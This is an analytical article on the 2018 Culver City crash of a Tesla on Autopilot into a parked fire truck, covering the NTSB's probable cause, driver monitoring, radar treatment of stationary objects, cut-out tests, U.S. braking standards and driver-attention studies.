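A camera pointed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention than a steering-wheel sensor does. The *Driver Monitoring Fact Sheet* (2022) from AAA, the American motoring association, describes a test of two cars that used cameras and two that monitored the steering wheel, on a 24-mile loop of toll road in southern California. AAA researchers drove the cars while observers in a second vehicle kept watch, and acted out three kinds of distraction for ten minutes each. In the first, they faced forward but looked down, with their hands off the wheel. In the second, they turned their heads toward the center console. In the third, they tried to beat the system, for instance by moving the wheel from time to time.

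The camera systems warned drivers who were looking down about 50 seconds sooner than the steering-wheel systems did, and drivers who were facing the console 51 seconds sooner. By moving the wheel only slightly, AAA's drivers could stay distracted for up to 5.65 minutes at a time in the cars without cameras, or about six miles at 65 mph. In the cars with cameras, they could be distracted for 2.25 minutes of a ten-minute drive. Four cars are too few to establish how much of the gap comes from the sensor and how much from the intervals the manufacturers chose. A company could combine torque sensing with a short interval, or a camera with a long one.

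The NTSB's March 2026 report on the two Ford crashes shows that drivers who mostly look away from the road can also avoid warnings from a camera-based system. In the last five seconds before the crash in San Antonio, Texas, the driver looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the countdown to a warning, so none came, although the NTSB judged the glances too short for the driver to recognize the stationary car as a hazard. In the Culver City car, a brief touch of the steering wheel also reset the warning timer.

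In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the system registered the direction of the driver's gaze but could not tell what the driver was looking at. The NTSB found that a phone held in the line of sight to the road would not set off a warning. It recommended evaluating patterns of glances over a longer period, so that many short looks away would add up, and called for U.S. performance standards for these systems. Tests by IIHS and by Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating program, were already more demanding than any U.S. requirement.

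Whether a camera would have prevented the Culver City crash depends on where the driver was looking, and accounts differ. If he was looking down at a phone in his left hand for more than a moment, a good camera system would probably have warned him well before the ten-minute timer ran out, and perhaps while he could still brake. If he was looking ahead at the back of a large SUV, there would have been no reason for a warning.

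## The 2018–2019 investigation of why the car sped up and did not brake

The car's own systems did not brake for the fire truck either. TACC accelerated the car toward it, forward collision warning activated half a second before the impact, and AEB never applied the brakes. The logs that Tesla gave the NTSB record when these things happened but not why. Much of the explanation therefore has to come from what engineers know about such sensors in general.

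### The last 15 seconds

The table follows the sequence in the NTSB's brief. The speed at the moment of the warning is estimated from the speeds before and after it.

| Time before impact | Tesla's speed | What the car detected ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | Rises from 9 to 18 mph | A lead vehicle 30 to 46 feet away |
| 7 to 4 s | Steady at 21 mph | A different lead vehicle, with the gap shrinking from 148 to 108 feet |
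| 4 to 3 s | About 21 mph | The lead vehicle moves right, out of the lane |
| 3 to 0.49 s | Rises from 21 to about 29 mph | Nothing |
| 0.49 s | About 29 mph | A stationary object; the collision warning activates |
| 0 s | 30.9 mph | Impact, with no braking by AEB or the driver |

The NTSB does not explain what happened to the closer of the two lead vehicles. That vehicle presumably changed lanes about eight seconds before the crash, because the next vehicle the Tesla followed was about 100 feet farther ahead. The second vehicle was the large SUV or pickup that the driver remembered. The NTSB calls this vehicle's departure a cut-out, a sudden lane change that reveals a stationary vehicle or object.

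The large vehicle was slowing down before it moved over. The gap shrank by 40 feet in three seconds while the Tesla held 21 mph, so the large vehicle must have averaged about 12 mph. Working backward from the impact, the fire truck was roughly 145 feet ahead of the Tesla four seconds before the crash. The large vehicle's rear bumper was then less than 40 feet from the truck. Its driver had slowed down and steered around the truck at close range. (These positions are approximate, since they depend on rounded speeds.)

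The Tesla was not following closely. At 21 mph, a gap of 108 to 148 feet takes 3.5 to 4.8 seconds to cover, about twice the gap it had kept to the closer vehicle. A tall vehicle that far ahead hides much less of the road than one just in front, so the driver may have been able to see part of the fire truck, or its upper lights, past it. He could also see the vehicle ahead slowing for three seconds. This favors the NTSB's view that he was not paying attention, although nobody has established when he could first see the fire truck.

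### Why TACC accelerated

In heavy traffic, the lead vehicle almost always determines the speed of a car on TACC, and the driver can forget the set speed. When the large vehicle left the lane, TACC had no lead vehicle to follow and began accelerating toward the set speed of 80 mph. The car gained about 10 mph in three seconds (0.15 g). At that rate, it would have needed about 18 seconds to reach 80 mph.

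The driver remembered a set speed of 65 mph, but the difference probably had little effect on the crash, because TACC would have accelerated from 21 mph toward either speed. The NTSB does not say whether a higher setting makes the car accelerate harder. Both settings were far above the speed of the traffic, which is common in a jam because drivers choose a speed for the open road and rely on TACC to slow the car behind the lead vehicle.

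In a narrow sense, then, TACC worked as designed. It is designed to treat a lane as clear if it has detected no vehicle there, which is correct nearly every time a lead vehicle moves over. When this is wrong, the car speeds up toward an obstacle when it has little room left. Waiting a second or two before accelerating would reduce this risk but would make the car respond sluggishly whenever the lane is clear.

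### How radar treats stationary objects

In *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, a review of research, test results and owner's manuals, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) write that radar is well able to detect stationary objects, but that the software often disregards them to avoid braking for no reason. They reject the common explanation for crashes like this one that radar cannot detect stationary objects.

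Besides distance, a car's radar measures how fast an object is approaching. It does so from the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when the distance between source and reflector is changing. When the car itself is moving, everything that stands still appears to approach it. *RadarTrack* (2025), a paper on estimating a car's speed by radar, gives the rule. If the car moves at speed *v*, a stationary object at an angle *θ* from the direction of travel approaches the radar at

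*v* cos *θ*

A moving object generally does not fit this rule because its own motion also affects the measurement, so the software can sort the echoes into those from stationary objects and those from traffic. With the Tesla moving at 21 mph, a parked truck directly ahead would approach at 21 mph, and a sign 10 degrees to the side at 20.7 mph. *RaMOD* (2026), a paper on detecting moving objects, notes that a vehicle matching the speed of the car carrying the radar shows almost no Doppler shift. A lead vehicle traveling at the Tesla's speed would therefore stand out from the stationary objects around the road, while the fire truck would not.

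Doppler measurements alone could not distinguish Engine 42 from the many other stationary objects along Interstate 405. A concrete barrier ran beside the carpool lane, and a patrol car was stopped on the left shoulder just before the truck. A system that braked for every stationary object near its path would have braked for the patrol car, even though it was not in the way. To respond only to the truck, the software had to determine that its echo came from an object that was in the lane and tall enough for the car to hit.

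Scholtes and Eckstein explain that automotive radars cover only a small vertical angle, which makes it hard to determine whether a car can pass under an object. Bridges and sign gantries are the classic problem. Tesla explained in a 2016 blog post, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016), that where the road dips under a bridge or a sign stands on a rise, the radar data often look like a collision course, and by the time the slope changes it is too late to brake. Small metal objects can also mislead the radar. According to Tesla's explanation in Fortune (2016), the curved bottom of a soda can on the road may look like a large and dangerous object.

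False braking is also dangerous, mainly because the car behind may hit the braking car. Tesla wrote in the same post, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, that frequent unnecessary braking would be very annoying at best and could injure people at worst. Scholtes and Eckstein cite an analysis by comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance equipment, of ten cases in which AEB braked but the human driver did not intervene. Overhead structures triggered two of them, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road triggered two more.

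Engineers therefore tend to discount stationary echoes, especially from objects that the radar has never tracked in motion. This rule is sensible in ordinary traffic, because the radar has already tracked a lead vehicle before it brakes to a stop, and the software continues to treat it as a vehicle. The rule fails in a cut-out, because the obstacle was already stationary when it came into view. The fire truck had parked well before the Tesla arrived, so the car had never tracked it as a moving vehicle.

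The NTSB did not report that the car's radar had detected the fire truck and discarded the echo, so that explanation of the Culver City crash is an inference. The agency wrote that stationary objects are challenging for manufacturers and that cut-outs add to the difficulty, but it did not describe the radar data from the last seconds before the crash in any detail.

### What the same sensors could do on a test track

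In the summer of 2016, NHTSA had already tested a car with the same basic equipment, one forward camera and one long-range radar. Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2017) describe the tests in *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300*. They drove a 2015 Model S toward a stationary dummy car at 15, 20 and 25 mph, both with and without cruise control. At 20 and 25 mph, they also tested cruise control together with automatic steering, which could not be engaged at 15 mph. The Tesla stopped in time in all 21 trials.

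With the cruise control on, the car braked so early that no collision warning sounded. It began braking 3.1 seconds before a collision would have occurred at 20 mph, and 3.9 to 4.2 seconds before at 25 mph. With the cruise control off, the warning sounded 2.4 to 2.8 seconds before a collision would have occurred at those speeds, compared with 0.49 seconds before the crash in Culver City.

So the sensors could detect a stationary vehicle at about the speed the Tesla was going when the lead vehicle moved aside. But the tests were easier than the real situation. The dummies resembled the backs of small cars, one the size of a Ford Fiesta and the other about the size of a Smart car. They stood squarely in the lane, and the test Tesla had a clear view of them as it approached. The testers also chose the earliest warning setting and the longest following gap.

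There was less time in Culver City. When the large vehicle left the lane, the fire truck was about 114 to 145 feet away, or 3.7 to 4.7 seconds at a steady 21 mph. To start braking as early as the test car, the Tesla would have had to recognize the truck within roughly a second, perhaps less than half a second, but it still had not done so two and a half seconds later.

Tesla had changed the software since those tests. It announced in its 2016 post that version 8 would process six times as many radar objects with the same hardware. The radar took a snapshot every tenth of a second, and the new software would compare several consecutive snapshots with the car's speed and expected path to determine whether an object was real. A radar working at that rate would have taken about 25 to 35 snapshots between the cut-out and the warning, so the need for several snapshots does not by itself explain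 such a long delay.

The post also described a way to reduce false alarms. Tesla's cars would record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects, and the company would compare when the software would have braked with what drivers actually did. This could teach the system which fixed objects are harmless, but it would not help with a fire truck that had only recently parked there.

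### Why automatic emergency braking did not activate

Tesla told the NTSB that its AEB needed the radar and the camera to agree before it would brake. This requirement guards against false alarms, because when the radar registers a bridge as an obstacle, the camera will usually not detect a vehicle there. But a failure of either sensor can prevent braking. Tesla also said that a vehicle's complex or unusual shape could delay or prevent its classification as a threat.

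Shape mattered because the camera's Mobileye EyeQ3 chip identified vehicles with the help of a large set of images of their rear ends, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the January 2017 report that closed the agency's first Autopilot investigation. In the Williston crash, the camera faced the side of the truck, which did not match. Engine 42's rear faced the camera, but at an angle, and it had equipment doors and diagonal tape where most vehicles have a trunk or a tailgate. The camera software quite plausibly took longer to recognize it than an ordinary car, or never recognized it at all.

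The angle could also have affected the radar. Scholtes and Eckstein report that a vehicle reflects radar most strongly when seen squarely from the front, back or side. This seems a weaker explanation, because a large truck covered in metal fittings has many surfaces that could reflect a signal back. The review notes that access ladders on trucks can reflect so strongly that they cause false detections.

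Glare may also have contributed. The NTSB's factual report lists bright light among the conditions that can impair AEB, and the driver had noticed that Autopilot worked poorly when the car faced the sun. Later investigators asked whether flashing emergency lights also interfere with the cameras. The NTSB had no data from the camera, so it could not determine whether the camera failed to detect the truck, detected it but did not classify it as a vehicle, or classified it correctly while the radar lagged behind.

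The wording of the brief suggests that the NTSB relied on general knowledge for this explanation. The brief's account of radar-camera agreement and unusual shapes closely follows NHTSA's 2017 report, as does its remark that a stationary vehicle is in view too briefly for the system to assess the threat. NHTSA had quoted nearly the same sentence from a 2011 study of test cars, which used it to describe vehicles crossing from the side. The explanation may still be right, but the brief contains no analysis showing that it applied to this crash.

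This also conflicts with what Tesla had said in public. In the 2016 post, quoted by CollisionWeek, Tesla wrote that radar could now serve as a primary control sensor "without requiring the camera to confirm" what it detected. The Culver City car received its software more than a year after this announcement. Perhaps the change applied to braking under TACC and not to AEB, or Tesla did not fully implement it on older cars. The NTSB did not address the discrepancy. If radar alone could have made the car brake, the camera's trouble with an angled truck does not fully explain why it did not.

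NHTSA noted in 2017 that Tesla's system was also designed to detect and avoid stationary objects in the car's path when TACC was on, and that Tesla had added braking for such objects through software updates. TACC was on in Culver City, but the brief does not explain why this function did not respond.

The lack of AEB in the last half second is easier to explain. In one NHTSA track test, the cruise control reacted late to a braking dummy car, and emergency braking started about 0.36 seconds after the collision warning. With the same delay, the Culver City car would have braked for only the last 0.13 seconds and lost less than 3 mph. That was a single trial with older software, but it suggests that AEB was of little use by then; the main failure was that the car detected the truck so late.

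### Could the car have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but did not publish a supporting calculation. Based on the logged speeds, the car covered roughly 114 feet (35 meters) in the last three seconds before the crash, assuming it accelerated evenly from 21 to 30.9 mph.

The estimates below, which are not the NTSB's, assume a dry road and full braking at 0.9 g, with the brakes taking effect at once. Forkenbrock and colleagues give friction values of 0.89 to 0.99 for the dry concrete of their test track, and this part of Interstate 405 is also concrete. The table places the cut-out three seconds before the crash, the later end of the NTSB's range. If it came four seconds before, the driver and the car each had another second.

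| What might have happened | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Driver brakes fully 1 second after the cut-out | Car stops about 60 feet short of the truck |
| Driver brakes fully 2 seconds after the cut-out | Car stops about 15 feet short |
| TACC brakes at its 0.5 g limit 1.5 seconds after the cut-out | Car stops about 18 feet short |
| Car brakes fully at the moment of detection, 0.49 seconds before the crash | Car hits the truck at 16 to 17 mph |
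| TACC holds 21 mph and nobody brakes | Car hits the truck at 21 mph, 0.7 seconds later |

A driver could have waited about two seconds after the cut-out and still stopped. Most drivers in the Volvo experiment avoided the obstacle with about three seconds' notice, even though they were going faster. The Culver City driver also had the slowing vehicle as an early sign of trouble. The estimate therefore supports the NTSB, but a driver who first looked up when the warning sounded had no real chance, because half a second is too short for most drivers even to get a foot onto the brake.

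TACC could apply at most half a g of braking, but that would have been enough to avoid the crash, without help from AEB or the driver, if braking had started within about 1.8 seconds of the cut-out. The car did not recognize the truck in time to do this.

Full braking at the moment of detection would have removed about 70% of the impact energy, the most that AEB could have achieved by then. A real system would have removed less. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit the truck at about 22 mph.

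Not accelerating would have helped almost as much. An impact at 21 mph carries less than half the energy of one at 31 mph, so the crash would have been less violent, and the driver and the sensors would have had another 0.7 seconds in which to avoid it.

### The cut-out tests of 2018

The Culver City car was an old model, but its trouble with cut-outs was already known and was not limited to Tesla. A year before the crash, NHTSA had described cut-outs as beyond the capabilities of the Level 1 and Level 2 systems of the time, and its report reproduced a warning about them from the manual of a 2016 Volvo.

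Euro NCAP tested ten cars for this problem in 2018, partly because the public was confused about self-driving technology. Schram's *Euro NCAP's First Step to Assess Automated Driving Systems* lists the cars, which came from ten different brands and included the Tesla Model S. It also describes a survey in which only 11% of respondents clearly stated that none of the car brands they were asked about offered self-driving technology.

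Euro NCAP's *#TestingAutomation* describes tests on a track with clearly marked lanes and a robot-controlled dummy vehicle. In the cut-out test, a vehicle ahead of the test car suddenly changed lanes and exposed a stationary one. In the cut-in test, a vehicle from the next lane moved abruptly in front of the car. CarAdvice's *Testing highlights ‘significant confusion’ around self-driving cars* reported that none of the ten cars could avoid a crash in these situations without the driver's help.

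The results for the Model S are close to what happened in Culver City. Euro NCAP's *Automated Driving 2018* (2018), the data sheet for that car, records that in the cut-in and cut-out tests the car responded and warned the driver very late or not at all. It did well when approaching slower or braking vehicles, however, and handled a stationary vehicle in plain view up to the highest speed tested. Euro NCAP saw a risk in this good performance, since drivers may rely too much on a car that nearly always brakes. The test car probably had a later generation of Autopilot hardware, as Tesla had been fitting new sensors since October 2016, so better equipment had not yet solved the problem.

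According to Euro NCAP's *2018 Automated Driving Tests*, some systems performed poorly even when the car simply approached a stopped vehicle, because their algorithms had difficulty identifying stationary objects. The tests were a preliminary evaluation, and the NTSB noted in 2019 that no validated standard protocol yet included cut-outs.

They have since moved closer to routine testing. Euro NCAP (2020) introduced a separate grading system and test protocol for assisted driving, and began with ten more cars, including a Tesla Model 3. Scholtes and Eckstein also list cut-out tests in a United Nations regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which monitor the road in the driver's place while they are on. They concluded from the 2018 and 2020 test campaigns that stationary vehicles were still a problem, mainly at higher speeds.

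### Standards and performance in 2025 and 2026

American requirements were much weaker at the time of the crash. NHTSA's rating program had just added AEB to its list of recommended technologies for 2018 models. In its test with a stopped vehicle, a car approached at 25 mph and had to slow by at least 9.8 mph, so it could pass and still hit the stopped vehicle at about 15 mph. The NTSB noted that Euro NCAP tested a wider range of speeds and targets and graded how well each system performed.

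In May 2024, NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, a standard that requires AEB and forward collision warning on new light vehicles. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid all contact with a vehicle ahead of it at speeds up to 62 mph, and must brake automatically at up to 90 mph if a collision with a vehicle is imminent. It must also detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

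This is a large improvement for a simple approach to a stopped car. The required speed is twice the Tesla's speed when it hit the fire truck. But the standard defines the lead vehicle as a test vehicle that is moving or stopped in the same lane as the car behind it and facing the same way, so a car could meet the standard without being tested against a truck parked at an angle. The requirements that Harris and colleagues describe also do not include a cut-out. Compliance would therefore not prove that a system does better after a cut-out, although one that recognizes stationary cars reliably at 62 mph probably would, since it would need less time to classify what it detects.

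The problem has also persisted in systems newer than the 2014 hardware. In the San Antonio crash that the NTSB reported on in March 2026, a Ford with its hands-free system engaged hit a stationary car on a highway. Radar researchers also still have to deal with the background of stationary objects. *RaMOD*, published in November 2026, uses the car's own motion to predict the Doppler pattern of stationary objects and suppresses that pattern before searching for moving ones. This is a reasonable way to detect moving traffic, but another part of the system has to detect stationary vehicles such as a parked fire truck.

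Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127, and small manufacturers have an extra year. An industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but rejected the other requests. The group challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the Trump administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years, which would move the main deadline to September 2031.

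## The probable cause published in September 2019 and the arguments over it

The car detected the fire truck too late to avoid it, but the NTSB did not name this as a cause of the crash. The agency published its work over two days in September 2019. On Tuesday the 3rd it released the factual report, which describes the evidence without drawing a conclusion about the cause. The brief, dated 22 August, came out on Wednesday the 4th with a probable cause in three parts:

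- The driver did not respond to the fire truck in his lane, because of inattention and overreliance on the driver-assistance system.
- Autopilot's design "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task".
- The driver used the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

The wording does not rank these parts. Levin and Beene recalled that the NTSB had treated Autopilot's design as a contributing factor in the Williston case, whereas here it made the design part of the cause. The change may reflect a harder view of Tesla. A simpler explanation is that the NTSB had only the Tesla and its driver to consider in Culver City, while at Williston it also blamed a truck driver who had turned across the Tesla's path.

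### Inattention and overreliance

The NTSB gave several signs that the driver was not attending to the road. He neither braked nor steered, he said that he never saw the truck, and he had a bagel, coffee and a radio to distract him. The last two signs are fairly weak, because the NTSB's two accounts of whether he saw the truck differ, and it called the bagel, coffee and radio only potential distractions. (Iaconangelo (2019), in *Feds*, reported that the agency had found him distracted by all three, which goes further than the brief.)

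The driver's failure to react is stronger evidence, because he had three to four seconds to do so. But the NTSB uses inattention to explain this failure and also uses the failure as evidence of inattention. That would not matter if only inattentive drivers failed to respond, but some drivers in the Volvo experiments did not respond even though they were watching the road.

The NTSB cites only one fact in its discussion as evidence of overreliance, that Autopilot detected no driver-applied torque in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds before the crash. The agency had called torque a poor measure of engagement in its Williston investigation because torque does not prove attention. It did not strictly contradict itself in Culver City, where it inferred a lack of engagement from missing torque. But the sensor can miss a light touch, which weakens that inference. *A conceptual framework for automation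 disengagements* quotes a Tesla user on how hard it can be to show the car a hand on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. The Culver City driver told the NTSB much the same thing.

The brief contains better evidence of overreliance that the NTSB did not use in its discussion. The driver called Autopilot reliable, ate breakfast while using it, and kept using it in traffic although he knew it sometimes had trouble when the vehicle ahead changed lanes. At Williston, the NTSB had inferred overreliance from the driver's pattern of use, and it could have done so again here. Its conclusion is probably right, but it chose weak evidence to support it.

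The brief also leaves open how inattention and overreliance were related. In its 2026 finding on the Ford crash in Philadelphia, the NTSB wrote that the driver's distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. (It named alcohol as well.) For Culver City, it listed inattention and overreliance without saying whether one led to the other. The relationship matters because drivers also look away in cars without automation. If this driver looked away because he trusted Autopilot, the automation helped cause his inattention, but if he would have looked away in any car, Autopilot mainly affected what the car did while he wasn't looking.

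### A design that let the driver disengage

The NTSB did not defend this part of the probable cause in its discussion, which covers the driver and then the sensors. The support comes from earlier in the brief, where the agency describes the rules for hands-off warnings and the record of detected torque. It also repeats its criticism of torque monitoring from the Williston report.

Autopilot "permitted" the driver to stop paying attention in a stronger sense than an ordinary car does. An ordinary car soon drifts out of its lane if its driver stops paying attention, while Autopilot kept driving for more than three and a half minutes without detecting the driver's torque on the wheel, and was not yet due to display a message. Even if his hand was on the wheel, the system kept driving without detecting it. The missing torque is therefore much better evidence about the design than about the driver,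 and the claim about the design is the best-supported part of the finding.

Whether Autopilot's design caused the crash depends on which alternative design it is compared with. If the driver was looking away, a system that worked only while he watched the road would probably have warned him or slowed the car in time. The shorter interval between torque warnings that Tesla later adopted might not have made a difference.

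*Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the official levels of automation, argues that the problem is Level 2 itself. In its account, people whose only job is to monitor lose track of the situation because they have too little to do most of the time and too much when something goes wrong. The idea goes back to Bainbridge's 1983 work. If it is correct, shorter warning intervals would help only somewhat, and the criticism would apply to every maker of Level 2 cars. The NTSB criticized how Autopilot checked on the driver, but not the decision to give him a monitoring job.

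### The car's own part in the crash

The NTSB described the late detection, the acceleration from 21 to 31 mph and AEB's failure to activate, but it left all three out of the probable cause.

There is a good case for this. At Level 2 the driver is responsible for hazards that the car misses, and Tesla had warned about this one. AEB is a last resort, and if its failure to act counted as a cause here, it would also be a cause of many rear-end crashes in which the driver wasn't looking. The NTSB also had no camera data, so it could not establish why detection came late. And it noted that several other models had done badly in tests with stationary vehicles, which suggests that the problem was a limit of the technology at the time, not specific to this car.

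The argument is weaker for the acceleration. AEB failed to prevent a collision, whereas TACC sped the car up toward the truck, which made the crash more violent and left less time to react. If a human driver had accelerated into a parked fire truck, the NTSB would surely have mentioned it in the probable cause.

Another, practical objection is that the NTSB determines causes to prevent future accidents, and this finding gives nobody a reason to make cars better at recognizing parked trucks. A finding about inattention and the design that allowed it leads instead to better driver monitoring. Some press coverage did address the car's performance, including a story in The Trucker that said the findings raised questions about a system that "failed to brake" in Culver City and in three fatal crashes.

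In February 2020, when the NTSB concluded its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, it listed the limitations of collision avoidance systems among seven safety issues and sought broader federal testing of those systems, CollisionWeek (2020) reported. The omission in the Culver City brief may therefore be due more to the short format than to a view that detection was unimportant.

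### Warnings in a manual the driver had not read

The NTSB quoted the owner's manual to show what Tesla's guidance was. In the manual, Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, not to rely on TACC for braking, and never to depend on Autosteer to determine the car's path. It adds that ignoring the TACC instructions can result in "serious injury or death".

One of Tesla's warnings describes almost exactly what happened in Culver City. Tesla wrote that TACC may not brake for stationary vehicles, "especially in situations when you are driving over 50 mph" and the vehicle ahead moves aside to reveal one. The Culver City car was going 21 mph when the vehicle ahead changed lanes. The warning was still accurate, because "especially" implies that the same thing can happen at lower speeds. But a driver could reasonably conclude from it that slow traffic was safer, and might relax in the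 conditions of this crash.

The driver had not read the instructions, but this hardly matters for the NTSB's finding, because a person can use a product contrary to its instructions without knowing them. He had also received some of the guidance in other ways. A Tesla salesman had taught him to use Autopilot, and the car displayed four messages that morning telling him to put his hands on the wheel, so it would be hard to argue that he did not know Tesla wanted them there. But nothing in the brief suggests that anyone had told him about the warning on stationary vehicles, although he had noticed some trouble with lane changes himself.

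Warnings can't protect drivers who haven't read them, and may help those who have less than one would hope. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study with 32 drivers, half of whom received information like that in a real car's manual. When the car braked for no reason, 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator. In a second scenario, the steering reached its limit in a curve, and all 32 drivers ended up in the oncoming lane. These tasks differ from braking for a fire truck, so the failure rates don't apply to the Culver City crash. However, the researchers designed the study for use in legal cases, and they concluded that the legal expectations placed on drivers of partly automated cars should be reconsidered.

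The misuse finding is therefore correct but does not explain much, because Tesla cannot learn from one driver's rule-breaking how to get the next driver to follow the rules. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* notes that safety investigations have cited overreliance in several crashes and have also called for more attention to misuse that a manufacturer could foresee.

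### Could an attentive driver have avoided the truck?

The NTSB wrote that an attentive driver "could have taken evasive action to avoid or mitigate the collision". This was physically possible, because the car could still have stopped if the driver had braked about two seconds after the lead vehicle moved over. It is less clear whether a person watching the road while Autopilot drove would have braked. The best-known evidence comes from the Volvo test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*.

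The study had 106 participants in all, but for the 30 in the first experiment the car braked by itself, so they could not crash. (Only one of those 30 steered before the car began to brake, and one was asleep.) The other 76, of whom 21 (28%) hit the object with their eyes on it, drove in five groups:

| Object in the lane | Instruction beforehand | Hands required on the wheel | Drivers who hit the object |
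|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage bag | Two-page manual | No | 5 of 16 |
| Garbage bag | Classroom training | No | 4 of 15 |
| Garbage bag | Classroom training | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Inflatable car | Classroom training | No | 3 of 15 |
| Inflatable car | Classroom training | Yes | 5 of 15 |

The figures add up, although Pipkorn and colleagues later rounded the crash rate generously to "one-third". With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 19% to 39%, and the differences between groups of 15 are far too small to interpret. Drivers hit the inflatable car about as often (8 of 30) as the garbage bag (13 of 46), which suggests that they didn't drive over the bag deliberately because it looked harmless.

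The classroom training is most relevant to the manual's warnings. It lasted half an hour, usually took place between a day and two weeks before the drive, and covered a case in which the car fails to detect an obstacle and the driver has to brake or steer. This was a far more thorough warning than an owner's manual provides, yet 16 of the 60 people who received it crashed. An earlier failure by the car didn't reliably make people more alert either. In the group of 16, the car drifted out of its lane after 15 minutes, and six drivers didn't correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the group hit the garbage bag.

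The claim that these drivers were attentive needs qualification. Among those with classroom training, 6 of the 16 who crashed had looked away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 70% of the crashers had paid little attention to the road ahead during the half hour before. Trust and inattention seem to have occurred together, so the experiment separates them less clearly than the 28% figure suggests. All the participants worked for Volvo, though not on automation. None drove the course without automation, so the experiment had no baseline.

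Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* compares Autopilot with manual driving in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. On a German test track, 39 people followed another car for about 30 minutes at up to 37 mph, 20 using Autopilot and 19 driving manually. The lead car then swerved around a stationary target about one second before reaching it. All the drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but three of the Autopilot drivers hit the target, while none of the manual drivers did. Half of the Autopilot drivers came within a second of a collision at the speed they were going, and no manual driver came that close.

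The difference in crashes could easily be due to chance. Wiggerich reports a p-value of 0.079, and Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives about 0.23. The evidence for a difference in safety margin is stronger. At the closest point, the Autopilot drivers were on average 1.3 seconds from a collision and the manual drivers 3.8 seconds. Part of this gap may come from the setup, because the Autopilot cars used the closest available following setting while the manual drivers chose their own distance.

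But the manual drivers also behaved differently. Many slowed down when the target first came into view, five to ten seconds before they would have reached it, and some changed lanes before the lead car did. Most of the Autopilot drivers waited for their car to deal with the target or warn them. Wiggerich suggests that the controls may encourage this, because a driver who brakes to open a gap switches the system off.

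These studies partly support the NTSB. Most drivers supervising the automation avoided the obstacle, even though they were traveling faster than the Tesla, and a fire truck with flashing lights is much easier to notice than a garbage bag. Still, 15% of the supervising drivers in one study and 28% in the other hit something in plain view. The NTSB's claim is therefore justified only if being attentive includes being ready for the car to do nothing.

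Later research has looked at ways to correct that expectation. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarizes experiments on failures that occur without a warning, including one in which drivers braked later than in manual driving. In another, drivers took over better when the car projected its planned path onto the windshield. This display shows drivers what the car is about to do, which a hands-on-wheel reminder does not. In Culver City it might have shown the Tesla's path running into the truck, but the driver would have had to be looking up to see it.

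### Tesla's reply and the press

Tesla's statement, quoted at length in the BBC's *Tesla Autopilot design 'led to' crash*, did not contest the NTSB's account of the crash. The company said that owners had driven billions of miles with Autopilot, and that its quarterly safety data indicated they were safer than drivers "operating without assistance". It also said it had updated its safeguards on every generation of hardware and changed the hands-on warnings.

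Autopilot would be worth having if it prevented more crashes than it caused, even if it made some drivers inattentive, but Tesla's safety figures could not show this by themselves. Tesla tells drivers to use Autosteer on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a fair comparison would need similar roads, cars and drivers. A good average would also not answer the NTSB's criticism that the system kept going without an engaged driver. The changes to the warnings came closer to answering it, and they suggest that Tesla saw room for improvement in the old intervals.

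The argument for holding the driver mainly responsible starts from his choices, such as setting the speed to 80 mph in a 65 mph zone, and from the people in the Prius, who saw the same truck and moved over. It is also consistent with the rules of Level 2 driving. Some headlines emphasized the driver too. The Hill ran *Driver error, 'overreliance' on autopilot cited in Tesla crash*, and the headline in ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, was about a driver who relied too much on Autopilot. The argument's weakness is that many of the test-track drivers, who were ordinary people given clear instructions, failed in a similar way.

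The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, took the opposite position and demanded a recall. It called a car that lets its driver ignore the road or fall asleep while accelerating into a fire truck "defective and dangerous", according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Autopilot Design, Plus Driver Error, to Blame for 2018 Crash* (2019). Nothing in the record suggests that this driver was asleep. The group combined the acceleration and the driver's disengagement in one complaint, which the NTSB had not done. Iaconangelo reported that the group also called the name "Autopilot" deceptive and said it encouraged the overreliance seen in the crash. The name may well have misled other drivers, but the Culver City driver, who thought it was wrong, is a poor example.

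Several headlines emphasized the design's role in the crash. The headline on Iaconangelo's article put the design "at fault", and Fox 5 New York's *NTSB: Tesla design flaw factor in crash*, an Associated Press story, called it a flaw, a word the NTSB had not used in the brief. Insurance Journal's and Levin and Beene's headlines divided the blame. The Culver City Observer's *NTSB Issues Report on Tesla Crash with Culver City Fire Engine* (2019) added a line about the coffee and the bagel.

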